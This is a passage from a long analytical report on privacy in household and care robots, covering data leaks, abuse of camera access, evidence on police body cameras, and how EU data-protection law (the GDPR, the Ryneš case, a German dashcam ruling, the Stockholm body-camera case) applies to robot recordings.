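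A robot can also expose a household without sending any video. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) used an AI tool to look for security flaws in three consumer robots, including a Hookii lawnmower. The mower stored more than 8.4 gigabytes of operating logs and 456 megabytes of 3D maps of the property but only about 18 megabytes of camera images, so deleting the images would have left almost all of the data.

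The Hookii mower sent its GPS position every 30 seconds and other operating data every five seconds, without encryption. Every Hookii mower used the same login details, and the researchers found 267 of them connected to the company's server. At least one outside client had downloaded 725 megabytes from that server over 49 days. The paper does not identify the client, which might have been legitimate. Owners had no way to opt in or out of the data collection. Blocking the mower on their home Wi-Fi would not reliably stop it, because the mower also had its own mobile connection.

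### People inside the home

In Taiwan, a man who suspected his wife of having an affair opened their robot vacuum's app to speak to her and saw her with another man on its live camera. He recorded the video and used it to win about $16,000 in damages from her and the other man for infringing his marital rights. A court then sentenced him to five months in jail and fined him about $4,700 for recording private activity without consent. *Your robotic vacuum is a witness* (Fradella, Grispos and Joun, 2026) considers both rulings defensible. But together they left him about $11,000 better off before any legal costs, so only the jail sentence would do much to deter another suspicious spouse.

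The husband already had access to the app, so encryption and a strong PIN would have made no difference. His wife and her guest needed a clear signal that someone was using the camera, one that the account holder could not turn off.

An abusive partner could exploit the same kind of access. Whoever sets up a robot usually controls its account, and may keep that control after moving out. Manufacturers' safeguards, such as no-go zones and requiring the owner to approve remote operators, give no protection if the owner is the abuser. The company might not notice anything suspicious in a session log, since it would show the usual account connecting at a usual time. The log would help the victim only if they could read it without the abuser's permission.

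Two incidents in the Ring case show other ways this could happen. In May 2018, an employee gave information about a customer's recordings to the customer's ex-husband. A whistleblower also told Ring that another employee had given cameras to numerous people, secretly watched their videos, and taken copies when he left the company. A robot given in the same way would be even more intrusive than a camera. These incidents don't show how common such abuse is, and the victims may never find out about it.

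People who receive care at home or in an institution often have little control over the devices that record them. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes*, a review by Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues (2026), reports that relatives often set up the technology in private homes, while staff handle many of its functions in care homes. It notes that clinicians may want detailed data while residents may want strict limits on what a robot records and shares. A camera that could show why a resident fell could also film a carer washing her. The review recommends blurred or abstracted views where staff don't need detail, stored summaries instead of raw data, and visible signs of what the robot is sensing and who can see the data. It does not measure how often residents come to harm.

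Cleaners, nannies and home carers may work for the person who controls the robot. That employer could use footage the robot recorded for navigation to check how long a cleaner rested, and a cleaner who objected might lose the job. This risk follows from the way these robots work, but there is much less evidence about it than about leaks and hacking.

### Recordings that customers thought they had deleted

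Ecovacs's privacy policy allows the company to collect maps of the home, voice recordings, photos and videos for research. According to *Deebot Robot Vacuums Are Using Photos and Audio to Train Their AI* (Schneier, 2024), the policy also allows the company to keep and use recordings after a customer has deleted them in the app. Without a delete button that removes every copy, a customer who deletes a video after an argument may lose access to it while the company keeps it. If the video also showed an accident, the company would have the only copy of the evidence.

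Ecovacs has said that it trains its AI only on data from customers who have joined its "Product Improvement Program", and that the robot anonymises the data before uploading them. This opt-in approach is better than 1X's opt-out approach. With the customer's permission, employees of Ecovacs's affiliates in China may view an image if the software cannot recognise an object in it, according to CHOICE's *What your robot vacuum knows about you*. According to Ecovacs's policy, the robot blurs any area where it detects a human shape. Even if the blurring works, it does not disguise a voice or a floor plan. The evidence against Ecovacs here is the wording of its policy, which does not show that a recording the company kept has harmed anyone.

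Deleted recordings may also survive at other companies. Google reportedly retrieved footage from a Nest doorbell camera for an abduction investigation despite earlier indications that it was gone, according to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*. The footage may have helped a victim, but people who delete a recording should at least know whether it still exists.

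Ring had also reused its customers' videos. Until December 2017, it mentioned "product improvement and development" in its terms but did not tell customers that employees and contractors could watch all their recordings for this purpose. The FTC's settlement required Ring to delete videos it had obtained before 2018, along with any models and algorithms it had built from them. Deleting models is a powerful remedy, but it came more than five years after Ring obtained the videos.

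### What people fear and what they change

Surveys and interviews can show what worries people about robots, but they are much weaker evidence of actual harm. *Privacy Communication Patterns for Domestic Robots* (Windl, Leusmann and colleagues, 2024) reports an online survey in which 90 people imagined owning each of 12 home assistants and rated their privacy concern about each on a 100-point scale. Some assistants stayed in one place while others could go anywhere in the home, and some could turn to look around or handle objects. Concern rose with both kinds of ability, but freedom of movement had the larger effect (0.226, compared with 0.059 for looking around and handling objects, on a scale from 0 to 1).

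The study's design may have exaggerated people's concern. Participants rated all 12 assistants, which encouraged them to compare them. The researchers also excluded 61 of the 151 recruits, mostly for giving very short or repeated explanations of their ratings. People who care little about privacy may have been more likely to give such answers.

For *Is it always watching?* (2025), Bell, Kwesi and colleagues interviewed 19 Americans in March and April 2024 about social robots, which are designed to interact with people. All the participants had owned smart home devices and used AI chatbots. To make the robot seem real, the interviewers pretended to be helping a company collect feedback on it, and revealed the truth afterwards. They did not mention privacy or security until the last part of the interview, so any earlier worries about them were unprompted.

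The participants worried about what a robot could infer from their data. If a child used the robot, they wanted complete control over the child's data and preferred the robot to ask permission each time it used the data. They also expected HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, to cover robots used for medical purposes, but it does not. This mistaken expectation may be the most important finding, because people who wrongly believe a law protects them have less reason to be careful about what they reveal.

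Many participants were interested in having such a robot despite their concerns. The sample was small and mostly highly educated, and about half had never heard the term "social robot". Neither study asked people to imagine being a guest or a cleaner in a home with a robot. Bell and colleagues do cite an earlier survey in which US adults, 80% of them parents, worried more about guests and children because those groups might be less aware of the privacy risks.

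Some of these fears might ease if people knew when a robot was recording. Windl and colleagues describe earlier interviews in which people did not mind a robot recording their interactions with it as long as they knew, but worried about accidental recordings. Some also assumed that a humanoid's camera worked like human eyes and could not see behind its back. In their own study, 22 people in focus groups helped develop 86 ways for a robot to show whether its camera, microphone or internet connection was on. Another 1,720 people rated these signals online, and most of the signals scored about equally well. The choice of signal may therefore matter less than whether an intruder can disable it, as was possible with Ecovacs's warning sound.

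Recording may also have a chilling effect, in which people avoid harmless behaviour because someone might be watching. They might stop discussing their health in the kitchen or invite friends over less often. To measure this, researchers would need to compare how people behave before and after a robot arrives, which neither study did.

The evidence of changed behaviour comes mostly from people who had learned about a security failure. Kelly's wife refused to let Fell test their vacuum at home, and after the test at the office Kelly began covering it with a dishcloth when it wasn't in use. Swenson put his vacuum in the garage and never switched it on again. These were reasonable responses to a known fault, and they don't show that people with secure robots censor themselves.

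### What an owner's consent covers

Manufacturers can reply that customers know these robots have cameras and agree to the terms. Colin Angle, then iRobot's chief executive, made a version of this argument after the Roomba leak, saying that the pictures came from "paid data collectors and employees" who had signed consent agreements. The argument is a fair reply to anyone who objects to all recording in the home, because adults who live alone can reasonably choose to share videos of themselves in return for money or a better robot.

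Even the people who signed iRobot's agreements had not necessarily agreed to what happened. The main agreement let iRobot use images and video for machine learning, but the agreements that testers shared with MIT Technology Review contained no explicit statement that other people would look at their pictures. iRobot said that the terms for particular tests covered this. One tester, Igor, who works in IT for a bank, understood that people would label the videos and thought iRobot had disclosed this responsibly. But he also said that the agreement did not excuse a system that let a contractor export the pictures.

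Consent is an even weaker defence when the recording shows someone other than the person who agreed to it. Albert Fox Cahn, director of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, objected that iRobot's agreement left one person to "unilaterally affirm the consent of every person within the home". iRobot encouraged its testers to keep children and anything else sensitive out of the robot's way, but this is hard to do in a family home when the robot cleans several times a week, and one of the leaked pictures showed a child.

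A host can usually set the rules at home, and a dinner guest who sees a robot can leave or ask the host to switch it off. But a guest who accepts being seen by a robot at dinner has not agreed to let a stranger label the video. Young children and many care residents can't leave, and a cleaner may not be able to afford to. Passers-by have no contact with the robot's owner. Delivery-robot firms already face lawsuits over biometric data.

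iRobot's agreement described the company as the controller of the testers' information, the term in EU data-protection law for whoever decides why and how personal data are processed. Deirdre Mulligan, a professor at UC Berkeley, argued that a manufacturer in this role can't "offload all responsibility" for privacy onto the person who takes the robot home. This seems right, because the manufacturer decides whether pictures leave the robot and who can open them. A bystander's protection should therefore not depend on which settings the owner chose.

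## Whether police body cameras made officers more accountable

Police body cameras, which officers wear on their uniforms to record encounters with the public, are the largest test so far of recording as a form of oversight. American police forces bought them rapidly after an officer in Ferguson, Missouri, killed Michael Brown in 2014. *Adopting and Implementing Body-Worn Cameras* (Henry, Rojek and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91.6% of the 699 agencies that answered a 2025 survey had cameras, up from 47% of agencies in 2016. The true share is probably lower, because only 28% of agencies responded and those with cameras may have been more likely to respond.

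Supporters hoped that cameras would make officers behave better, settle disputes about what had happened, and raise trust in the police. Cameras could achieve one of these without the others. For example, footage might prove that an officer hit someone even though the camera didn't deter the officer.

### Whether officers behave better

Early enthusiasm for body cameras came largely from an experiment in Rialto, California, that began in 2012. Researchers randomly chose the shifts on which the department's 54 patrol officers would wear cameras, and compared them with the other shifts. Use of force fell by 50%, according to R Street Institute's *The Past, Present, and Future of Police Body Cameras*, or by 59%, according to Jacques (2016), in *Evidence in focus*. The higher figure may come from a comparison with the year before the trial. A department this small has few incidents of force in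 a year, so a handful more or fewer can change either percentage a great deal.

A much larger trial began in Washington, DC, in 2015. Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock randomly assigned cameras to 1,189 officers, left another 1,035 without them, and tracked both groups for at least seven months (*A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*). They published their analysis plan before they had the results, so they could not pick the most flattering outcome afterwards.

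*Body‐worn cameras’ effects on police officers and citizen behavior* (Lum, Koper and colleagues, 2020) combined the results of 30 studies of cameras, 20 of them randomised. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings* (Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues, 2025) combined 18 studies of American police reforms, but only ten concerned cameras, so its averages also reflect measures such as training.

| Study | Size and design | Change in use of force | Change in complaints |
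|---|---|---|---|
| Rialto | 54 officers, random shifts | −50% or −59% | −88% or −90% |
| Las Vegas, as listed by R Street Institute | 416 officers, random volunteers | −11.5% | −16.5% |
| Washington, Yokum and colleagues | 2,224 officers, random officers | +74 a year per 1,000 officers (not significant) | +57 a year per 1,000 officers (not significant) |
| Lum and colleagues | 30 camera studies | −6.8% (not significant) | −16.6% |
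| Jefferys and colleagues | 18 studies of various reforms | −11% (not significant) | −18% (not significant) |

"Not significant" means that chance could easily have produced a difference of that size. In Washington, the 95% confidence interval for use of force ranged from about 97 fewer incidents per 1,000 officers a year to 245 more. Cameras may have slightly reduced or slightly increased force there, but the trial is strong evidence against expecting improvements like Rialto's everywhere.

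The fall in complaints is the most consistent result, although it is only just statistically significant in the 2020 review, with a confidence interval from a 30% fall to a 0.7% fall. It is also hard to interpret, since officers may have treated people better, or people may have decided not to complain because they thought the video would make them look bad or make the incident seem too minor.

### Why the results differ

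A body camera can't make an officer more accountable if the officer leaves it off. Lum and colleagues found that officers with cameras used force 22% more often than those without where departments gave them wide freedom over when to record, and 16% less often where they had little or no freedom. Neither figure is statistically significant by itself, but the trend across the studies is. The pattern is clearer for compliance. Force fell by 29% in the five studies where officers mostly followed the trial's instructions, and rose by 20% in the ten where they often did not.

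These comparisons are the best evidence that cameras can restrain officers, but they do not prove it. Researchers did not randomly assign the departments' rules, and a well-run department may have both stricter camera rules and better supervision. Washington's results also weaken the argument that poor results elsewhere came from officers leaving cameras off. On 98% of days in 2016, its officers averaged at least one uploaded video per call attended by an officer with a camera. On the other days, they uploaded 96% of the expected number. Some calls may still have gone unrecorded, since one call can produce several videos, but probably not enough to explain why force did not fall.

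Other departments had much more trouble getting officers to comply. The 2020 review rated compliance as low in 11 of its 30 studies. Where researchers had measured compliance, "low" meant more than 25% non-compliance. In 13 other studies, the reviewers could not tell whether officers had complied. Magaloni, Melo and Robles (2023) avoided this uncertainty in a study of 52,000 officer shifts in a Rio de Janeiro favela by separately tracking whether officers wore their cameras and whether they turned them on.

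Cameras that switch on automatically in response to set triggers could take the decision to record away from officers, but only 1.3% of agencies with cameras in the 2025 survey said theirs did this. Far more, 85.3%, had cameras with a rolling buffer that saves video from just before the officer presses record, but this doesn't help if the officer never presses it. Some police forces have not required officers to record. New South Wales Police did not commit to compulsory recording whenever officers use force or a police power until after reporting by the ABC, according to Police Professional's *Do body cameras change police behaviour?*.

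Spillover between the groups may also have hidden some of the benefit. An officer without a camera may behave more carefully beside a colleague who has one, and in Washington about a third of calls involved both kinds of officer. In Rialto, the same officers worked with and without cameras, so habits from one shift could carry over to the next. According to the 2020 review, spillover probably affected at least 80% of its studies. But if spillover had hidden a large benefit in Washington, use of force should have fallen in both groups after the cameras arrived, and Yokum and colleagues found no such fall.

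Trials usually count the force that officers report, and officers who know that a video exists may report a minor shove they would otherwise have left out. Reported force could then stay level while actual force declined. Yokum and colleagues could not measure unreported force, but they thought it implausible that cameras had greatly reduced it while barely affecting reported force.

Cameras may also fail to deter because people forget about them. The 2020 review cites three studies in which most members of the public did not remember whether the officer they had met was wearing a camera. Making the camera more obvious may not solve this. Police1 cites a trial of yellow stickers as evidence that visual cues alone do not necessarily reduce force, though the trial took place in one city and relied on officers' own reports.

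### Footage that nobody watches

An officer has little reason to fear a recording that no supervisor will see. Departments mostly review incidents someone has already flagged, such as a use of force or a complaint, plus a handful of random videos each month or quarter. In Washington, officers with cameras uploaded about 665 videos a year, averaging 11 minutes each. A supervisor who watched five of an officer's videos every month would see 9% of them, and one who watched five every quarter would see 3%. Watching everything from 1,000 such officers would take about 122,000 hours a year, the full-time work of roughly 70 people, even without pausing or taking notes.

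Reviewing footage also matters only if it has consequences. In the 2025 survey, 97.6% of agencies with cameras agreed that they protected officers from unwarranted complaints, but only 66.9% agreed that they helped to identify misconduct that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. These figures are departments' opinions of their own programmes, so they are weak evidence of how much misconduct the cameras caught. They suggest that police value the cameras more as a defence than as a way to find misconduct.

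Software could check far more footage than supervisors can. One product, Truleo, transcribes the audio and flags both unprofessional language and good examples of calming a situation down. A company representative told the R Street Institute that 30 departments used it. Adoption of AI review software is still low overall. Henry and colleagues found that 20 of the agencies they surveyed had adopted it and another 43 were considering it.

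The best evidence on such software comes from two randomised trials in large American police agencies. Adams, McLean and Alpert (2026), in *Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence*, call the results "mixed but positive". That is encouraging because the trials tested a routine check of what officers did, which most camera programmes lacked. But two agencies are too few to show where the method works.

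Screening software also makes mistakes. It may flag an officer who is quoting a suspect's swearing, or misunderstand sarcasm and local slang. A system that analyses only audio could miss a silent shove. Officers in a 2025 study cited by R Street considered AI review significantly less fair than ordinary review, and thought random checks by a human supervisor were fairer. If software chose the clips and a person judged them, that would solve some of these problems, but the person would never see incidents the software missed.

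### Whether footage settles disputes

Cameras have a better record as a source of evidence than as a deterrent. R Street Institute lists a 2023 study in which cameras led to a 9.9% increase in the share of complaints that investigators upheld and to fewer dismissals. It also reports more charges and guilty pleas in domestic violence cases in Phoenix. Video may be especially useful in such cases if the victim later feels unable to testify. Washington's trial found no effect on prosecutions, but its researchers could track only the charges made at arrest, not changes prosecutors made later.

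Not having a recording can also cause problems. In July 2026, federal immigration agents without body cameras shot and killed two men, one in Houston and one in Biddeford, Maine. *Local Police Figured Out Body Cameras Years Ago. Why Hasn't ICE?* (R Street Institute, 2026) reports that grainy security footage was the closest thing investigators had to an objective record in the Maine case. *Lack of body cameras on ICE agents fuels more uncertainty* (Alvarez, Lybrand and Levenson, 2026) reports that the Secretary of Homeland Security had promised to deploy cameras "rapidly" after agents killed two US citizens that January.

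Body camera video may not give a fair account of an encounter, because the camera points away from the officer and shows the other person's face and hands much better than the officer's own. A robot's cameras have a similar blind spot, although its decision log can fill in some of what the robot was doing.

### Whether cameras raise trust

The case that cameras raise trust is the weakest of the three. A trial protocol, *Body-worn cameras to prevent workplace aggression among ticket inspectors*, cites one study in which people rated their treatment as fairer when the officer had a camera. Among agencies with cameras, 57.5% believed the cameras had improved relations with the community, but police opinion is poor evidence of whether the public trusts them. The 2020 review found that research had not established whether cameras improved these relations.

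Police control of the footage may be part of the problem. *How Police Have Undermined the Promise of Body Cameras* (Umansky and Farooq, 2023) found that departments routinely refuse to release recordings, even when officers kill someone. A family that knows a video exists but cannot see it may well trust the police less than if there had been no camera.

### State power and private products

Police officers can detain people and use force on them, and nobody can choose a different police force during an arrest. This is a strong reason to record officers, even if it means some loss of privacy. A robot manufacturer has no such power over a household, and a dissatisfied owner can switch the robot off. The case for recording is therefore weaker in the home, and it has to rest on the robot's physical danger and the access it gives to strangers. Care residents are more like someone the police have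 stopped, because many of them can't leave.

A household robot could also record far more than a body camera. Washington's figures work out to about 122 hours of video per officer each year. A robot that saved video for eight hours a day would save 2,920 hours a year, 24 times as much, nearly all of it showing people who had done nothing to justify an investigation.

Police cameras enter homes and hospitals, where rules written for the street can fail. In Tempe, Arizona, the police changed their policy after the television station ABC15 revealed that officers had recorded a mostly naked woman. The new policy forbids officers to take off their cameras and use them as stationary recording devices (Biscobing, 2026, *Tempe changes body camera policy after ABC15 report*). A robot parked in a bedroom with its camera on is also a stationary recording device. If the Tempe police consider this too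 intrusive for a trained officer investigating a possible crime, manufacturers need a very good reason to allow it during ordinary family life.

### Machines that cannot be deterred

The theory behind body cameras is that people who know they are being watched will follow the rules to avoid embarrassment or punishment. Keeping a log does not make a robot's grip controller handle a glass more carefully, so the disappointing results of body camera trials are not evidence against recording a robot's faults. Engineers can use a log to find a fault and then send the correction to every robot of the same model, whereas a police department cannot improve all its officers that way after reviewing one video.

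Recording might still influence manufacturers, because they have a reason to test their robots more thoroughly if they expect investigators to read the logs. But a manufacturer, like a police department, also holds the evidence that could be used against it. The experience of police departments is a reason not to let the manufacturer alone decide what an injured person may see.

### Remote operators and care staff

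The comparison holds best for remote operators. Recording might deter them because their employer can check what they do and they could lose their jobs. The police results suggest that the operator should have no control over the recording. This is easier to arrange for robots than for police, because officers sometimes forget to turn on their cameras, while a robot company can design its software to refuse a connection unless the session log is running.

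The company would also have to examine the logs and act on them, as the Ring case showed. Software can flag unusual sessions without opening any video of the home, which avoids the main privacy drawback of screening police footage. A company could test whether audits deter misuse by auditing a randomly chosen half of its operators more heavily. Spillover would be less of a problem than in the police trials because two operators would rarely attend the same session, although they might still talk about the audits.

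Care homes also resemble policing in some ways. Staff have power over people who may be unable to leave or complain, and a dispute about a bruise can come down to one person's word against another's. A robot's recording could settle the dispute, but it would reduce residents' privacy, and carers would be observed for whole shifts instead of during occasional incidents.

Evidence from outside policing is limited. According to the ticket-inspector protocol, studies of cameras on prison staff and ambulance crews have typically not been randomised trials. The protocol's own trial concerns aggression against inspectors at work, whereas a care home would need evidence on whether recording protects residents from staff. A resident with dementia may not remember that there is a camera or be able to ask anyone to check the footage.

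## What data-protection law allows a robot to record

A care home that wants to use its robot's recordings to settle disputes between residents and staff first needs a legal basis for filming them. In the European Union, the main data-protection law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. It has no rules for robots, so manufacturers and care homes have to apply its general principles to cameras that move around. The United States has no general federal privacy statute, and a robot maker there must comply with separate laws on recorded speech, children's data and face scans.

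### Which robot data are personal

The GDPR covers personal data, meaning any information about a person whom someone could identify with reasonable effort. Video of a face and a recorded voice both qualify. *Data protection and Physical AI*, a guide for robot makers by the law firm CMS, explains why less obvious data often do too.

A point cloud, the set of 3D points that a lidar or depth camera measures, can show the outline of a body and the way someone walks, even though it contains no photographs. Someone who knows the place and time can often identify the person, which would take very little effort in a home with two residents. A floor map is personal data if the company can link it to the occupant, for example because it stores the map under a customer's account.

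Even joint data, the angles and speeds of a robot's limbs, can be personal data. When someone guides the robot's arm by hand to teach it a task, the joint sensors record that person's movements, and the touch sensors record contact with their body. The decision log of the spilled glass is probably personal data too, because it describes what happened in an identifiable family's kitchen. The GDPR therefore covers nearly everything a household robot stores. A company has to justify keeping a decision log, though it can do so more easily than for video.

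Older factory robots mostly avoided the problem because a conventional safety scanner sends the machine essentially a single bit, indicating whether something has entered the protected area.

The GDPR still applies to a video with blurred faces if the company also keeps the original, because the company can still match the two. Lawyers call such data pseudonymised. The EU Court of Justice affirmed in September 2025 that pseudonymised data is personal data in some circumstances, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

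Stricter rules apply to biometric data that a company uses to identify people. A robot that detects a person and brakes generally falls outside those rules, but one that recognises its owner's face falls under them. Recognising the owner lawfully is difficult because the software also has to scan everyone else's face to rule them out. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concludes in its guidelines on video that a hotel using cameras to recognise VIPs who have agreed to this would also need the consent of every other guest the cameras scan. By the same reasoning, a manufacturer that matched faces in its cloud would need consent from the owner's dinner guests. Identifying the owner by PIN or phone would avoid this problem.

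### Why the household exemption stops at the cloud

The GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activity. Without this exemption, anyone who filmed a birthday party would have legal duties towards each guest. An owner whose robot stays indoors and keeps its recordings on the device can normally rely on the exemption.

The leading case on the exemption concerned a fixed camera. František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, put one under the eaves of his house after attackers repeatedly broke his windows. It filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the entrance of the house opposite, and stored the video on a hard drive that overwrote itself when full. In October 2007, someone broke another window with a catapult, and Ryneš gave the police a recording that helped them identify two suspects. One suspect then challenged the legality of the camera.

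The EU Court of Justice held in 2014 that the household exemption did not protect Ryneš, because his camera partly covered a public space. The Court was applying the GDPR's predecessor, which had the same exemption. It did not hold that the filming was illegal, and it accepted that protecting his home and family could be a legitimate interest. A robot lawnmower that films the pavement, or a humanoid that takes out the bins, could bring its owner under the GDPR in the same way.

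The GDPR's household exemption does not cover the manufacturer's cloud, even if the robot never leaves the living room. The exemption depends on who processes the data, and a company that stores customers' videos does so as a business. According to the GDPR's preamble, the regulation applies to companies that provide the means for household processing. A guest whom the robot films indoors therefore usually has no GDPR claim against the host but does have rights against the manufacturer, including the right to request a copy of the video. That request is awkward to grant when several people appear in the same video.

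The owner's exemption is less certain when cleaners or nannies work in the home. An owner who watches recordings to check on a paid cleaner is acting as an employer, which is arguably not a purely personal activity.

### Who is responsible for the recordings

The GDPR places most duties on the controller. A company that handles data only on a controller's instructions is a processor, which has fewer duties and no right to use the data for its own purposes. A manufacturer can be a processor for one use of a recording and a controller for another.

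| Situation | Usual controller |
|---|---|
| A home robot keeps its recordings on the device for the owner's private use | None, because of the household exemption |
| A home robot sends its recordings to the manufacturer's cloud | The manufacturer |
| A hospital runs a robot, and the manufacturer hosts the data on its instructions | The hospital |
| The manufacturer uses the hospital's recordings to improve its products or train its models | The manufacturer, sometimes jointly with the hospital |

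A manufacturer that studies a robot's recordings to repair faults may be acting for its customer or for itself. If a hospital asks the manufacturer to fix a robot that keeps dropping trays, the engineer who studies the recording is probably working on the hospital's behalf. If the manufacturer then adds the recording to a collection for studying faults across all its robots, it is pursuing its own purpose and becomes a controller. The manufacturer needs its own legal basis for that use, and the hospital needs one for handing over the data.

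CMS points out that the GDPR's rules on international transfers apply when a remote operator outside the EU looks through the cameras of a robot inside it. The company needs a recognised safeguard, such as standard contract clauses approved by the European Commission, unless the Commission has found that the operator's country protects data adequately.

### Owners, bystanders and employees

A controller needs a legal basis for each use of personal data, and one camera image may need several because it shows several people.

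The legal basis for processing the owner's data is usually the contract. A robot cannot clear the table without processing images of the table and whoever is sitting at it. But the contract covers only what the service requires, and only the data of the person who signed it. Training future models goes beyond what the service requires, so the manufacturer needs either consent or a legitimate interest to use the data for that.

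1X trains its NEO robot on owners' recordings unless they opt out. This would be hard to defend as consent in the EU, because the GDPR requires a clear affirmative act, and failing to opt out is not one. 1X could claim a legitimate interest instead, but it would then have to justify using guests' data as well as the owner's.

Passers-by and guests have no contract with the manufacturer, and a delivery robot cannot realistically collect consent from everyone on a pavement. That leaves legitimate interest as the legal basis. To rely on it, the company must have a lawful purpose, the processing must be necessary for that purpose, and the interests of the people recorded must not outweigh it. The GDPR gives particular weight to children's interests.

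A company has a much stronger case for recording if it processes images on the robot, removes identities before storing anything and deletes the rest quickly. Saving a minute of video around the spilled glass would probably be allowed, since the guest also benefits from knowing what happened to the laptop. Keeping video of the whole evening to train a model probably would not be, because the guest gets nothing in return and the company can train on recordings of people who agreed.

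CMS thinks manufacturers usually can't justify filming as a legal obligation under safety law, because safety law requires them to control risks but doesn't specify whether to use a camera or a barrier. Safety still counts heavily in the balancing test, and a law that specifically requires a company to keep a log can be the legal basis for keeping it.

The GDPR also allows a robot to process personal data to protect someone's life. If the assistance robot in the fictional case of Rose had found her unresponsive on the floor, it could have sent her picture and location to the emergency services on this ground. This would not have justified filming her continuously in case she fell. A care robot that records falls or medication also handles health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly, so a legitimate interest alone is not enough to justify recording it.

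Employees are a separate case because an employer can use safety data to monitor them. A robot that carries laundry through a care home also records how fast the staff work and where they go. In Germany, an employer can process data that are necessary for the job or that a collective agreement covers. The works council, which represents the staff, must also agree to any device capable of monitoring their performance, even if the employer does not plan to use it that way. This protects staff better than individual consent, since a carer may fear losing their job if they refuse to sign a form.

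### Three principles as design constraints

Data minimisation is one of three GDPR principles that limit what engineers can build. It allows a controller to process only the data it needs. A robot without cameras would be dangerous, so the principle can't rule them out, but it does affect the resolution of the images, where the robot processes them and whether it stores them. Many sensor chips can now detect a person or estimate a body pose before the robot's main computer receives the image. A manufacturer could have the sensor send only the result, such as "person two metres ahead".

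The GDPR also requires controllers to consider the state of the art when designing their systems. As such chips become common, manufacturers will find it harder to justify sending full video to their servers.

Data minimisation can destroy images that investigators need after an accident. A rolling buffer resolves most of this conflict because it keeps images just long enough for the robot to save them if there is a collision.

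Under purpose limitation, a company must state specific purposes when it collects data and may not later use the data for an incompatible purpose. Amazon's plan to use the Astro robot's maps to improve "Amazon's services" looks too vague to meet this requirement. A company that wants to train a model on recordings it made for navigation must show that the two purposes are compatible or find a separate legal basis.

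The EDPB accepted in a 2024 opinion that a legitimate interest can justify training a model if the company passes the three-step test and adds strong safeguards. It also warned that a trained model is not automatically anonymous. If someone could extract personal data from the model, the GDPR still applies to it, and a person in the training videos could ask the company to erase their data from it, which is very hard to do.

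Storage limitation means that a controller may keep identifiable data only as long as its purpose requires. The principle sets no fixed period, but the EDPB's video guidelines advise controllers to erase recordings after a few days in most cases, ideally automatically. They add that the longer controllers keep recordings, especially beyond 72 hours, the stronger their reasons must be. In the guidelines' example of a small shop, 24 hours is enough because the owner would normally notice vandalism the same day.

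A family would notice a wet laptop just as quickly, but a bruise on a care resident might go unnoticed for a week, so a care home could argue for keeping video longer. Neither case would justify keeping months of video in case it becomes useful.

Full rosbags conflict with all three principles. CMS recommends that companies log selectively, anonymise data before storing them and set different retention periods for different kinds of data. It also recommends a data protection impact assessment, which is a written analysis of the risks and how the company will reduce them. The GDPR requires this assessment for systematic, large-scale monitoring of public areas, so many fleets of delivery robots would need one.

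### The German dashcam ruling

Courts have already considered cameras that film continuously in case of an accident. In Magdeburg, two cars collided while turning left side by side, and each driver accused the other of leaving their lane. One driver had a dashcam, but the local court and then the regional court refused to look at the video, and he recovered only half of his damages.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided the case, VI ZR 233/17, on 15 May 2018. It held that the driver had broken data-protection law by filming his whole journey without a specific reason. The filming was not necessary to protect his interests, because a dashcam can use a rolling buffer, overwriting its recordings at short intervals and saving them only when it detects a collision or hard braking.

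The court nevertheless allowed the video as evidence. Illegal recording did not automatically rule it out, and the judges weighed the other driver's privacy against the recording driver's interest in proving his claim. They noted that the collision happened on a public road, where anyone could have watched, and that German law already required drivers in an accident to identify themselves. They sent the case back to the regional court to decide who was at fault.

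The court applied German law from before the GDPR, which took effect ten days later. CMS still treats the ruling as a model for robots, under which they may use camera images to navigate but may not store all of them. This reading is fair because the GDPR's legitimate-interest test also requires necessity.

Because the court admitted the video, a manufacturer that illegally kept everything might be fined and still win a lawsuit with the footage, which weakens its incentive to delete recordings. But the judges relied heavily on the public setting, so a court might well exclude a video of a family's bedroom, or admit only the seconds that show the accident.

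### The Stockholm ticket inspectors

In December 2025, the EU Court of Justice considered a case involving a rolling buffer but did not rule on whether the buffer was legal. Storstockholms Lokaltrafik (SL), which runs Stockholm's public transport, had given its ticket inspectors body cameras to deter and document violence, confirm the identity of passengers they fined, and support later legal proceedings.

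*Body Cameras And The GDPR* (Cassar, 2026) describes the body cameras worn by SL's inspectors, which recorded picture and sound throughout a shift but overwrote the recording after one minute. Pressing a button stopped the deletion and also saved the preceding 60 seconds. SL told its inspectors to press it when they issued a fine or faced a threat.

Sweden's data-protection authority fined the public transport operator SL 16 million kronor, 4 million of it for failing to inform passengers properly, according to Pingen (2026), in *ECJ Clarifies GDPR Information Duties for Body Cameras in Public Transport*. SL argued that it had collected the data indirectly. Article 13 of the GDPR requires a controller that collects data directly from a person to inform them at that moment, while Article 14 gives a controller that obtains data from another source up to a month to do so. A Swedish appeal court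 agreed with SL that Article 13 did not apply, and the Supreme Administrative Court referred the question to the EU Court of Justice.

The Court held that Article 13 applied because data come directly from a person if that person is the source, even if they do nothing to provide the data and don't know that a camera is on. Otherwise companies could film people secretly and tell them weeks later. SL also relied on the different wording of the Swedish version of the GDPR, but the Court replied that the regulation must mean the same thing in every language.

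A controller can put the most important information on a warning sign and the rest somewhere easy to reach, according to the Court's press release, *GDPR* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2025). It does not have to recite a full privacy notice to each passenger. The required information includes who the controller is, why it is filming, who will receive the data and how long it will keep the data.

The formal ruling in *Case C-422/24, Storstockholms Lokaltrafik* (SL) (2026) covers only the question about notice. The other 12 million kronor of the fine was for breaches that were not before the Court, so companies can't cite the case as approval of a one-minute buffer. The ruling does suggest that a buffer doesn't remove the duty to inform people, since SL's cameras overwrote most of what they recorded and the Court made no exception for this.

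The ruling should apply to robots, which also collect data by observing people. A delivery robot could carry a pictogram, the company's name and a QR code that links to the full notice. Erin Relford, a privacy engineer at Google, recommends in an IAPP article that companies also put notices at the entrances to areas where robots work, and use lights or sounds to show when cameras and microphones are on.

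Giving notice is harder in a private home, because the manufacturer is the controller but never meets the guests. It could ask the owner to warn them, but if the owner forgot, the manufacturer would be in breach. A visible label and a recording light on the robot are more reliable, although neither helps a toddler or a resident with dementia.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

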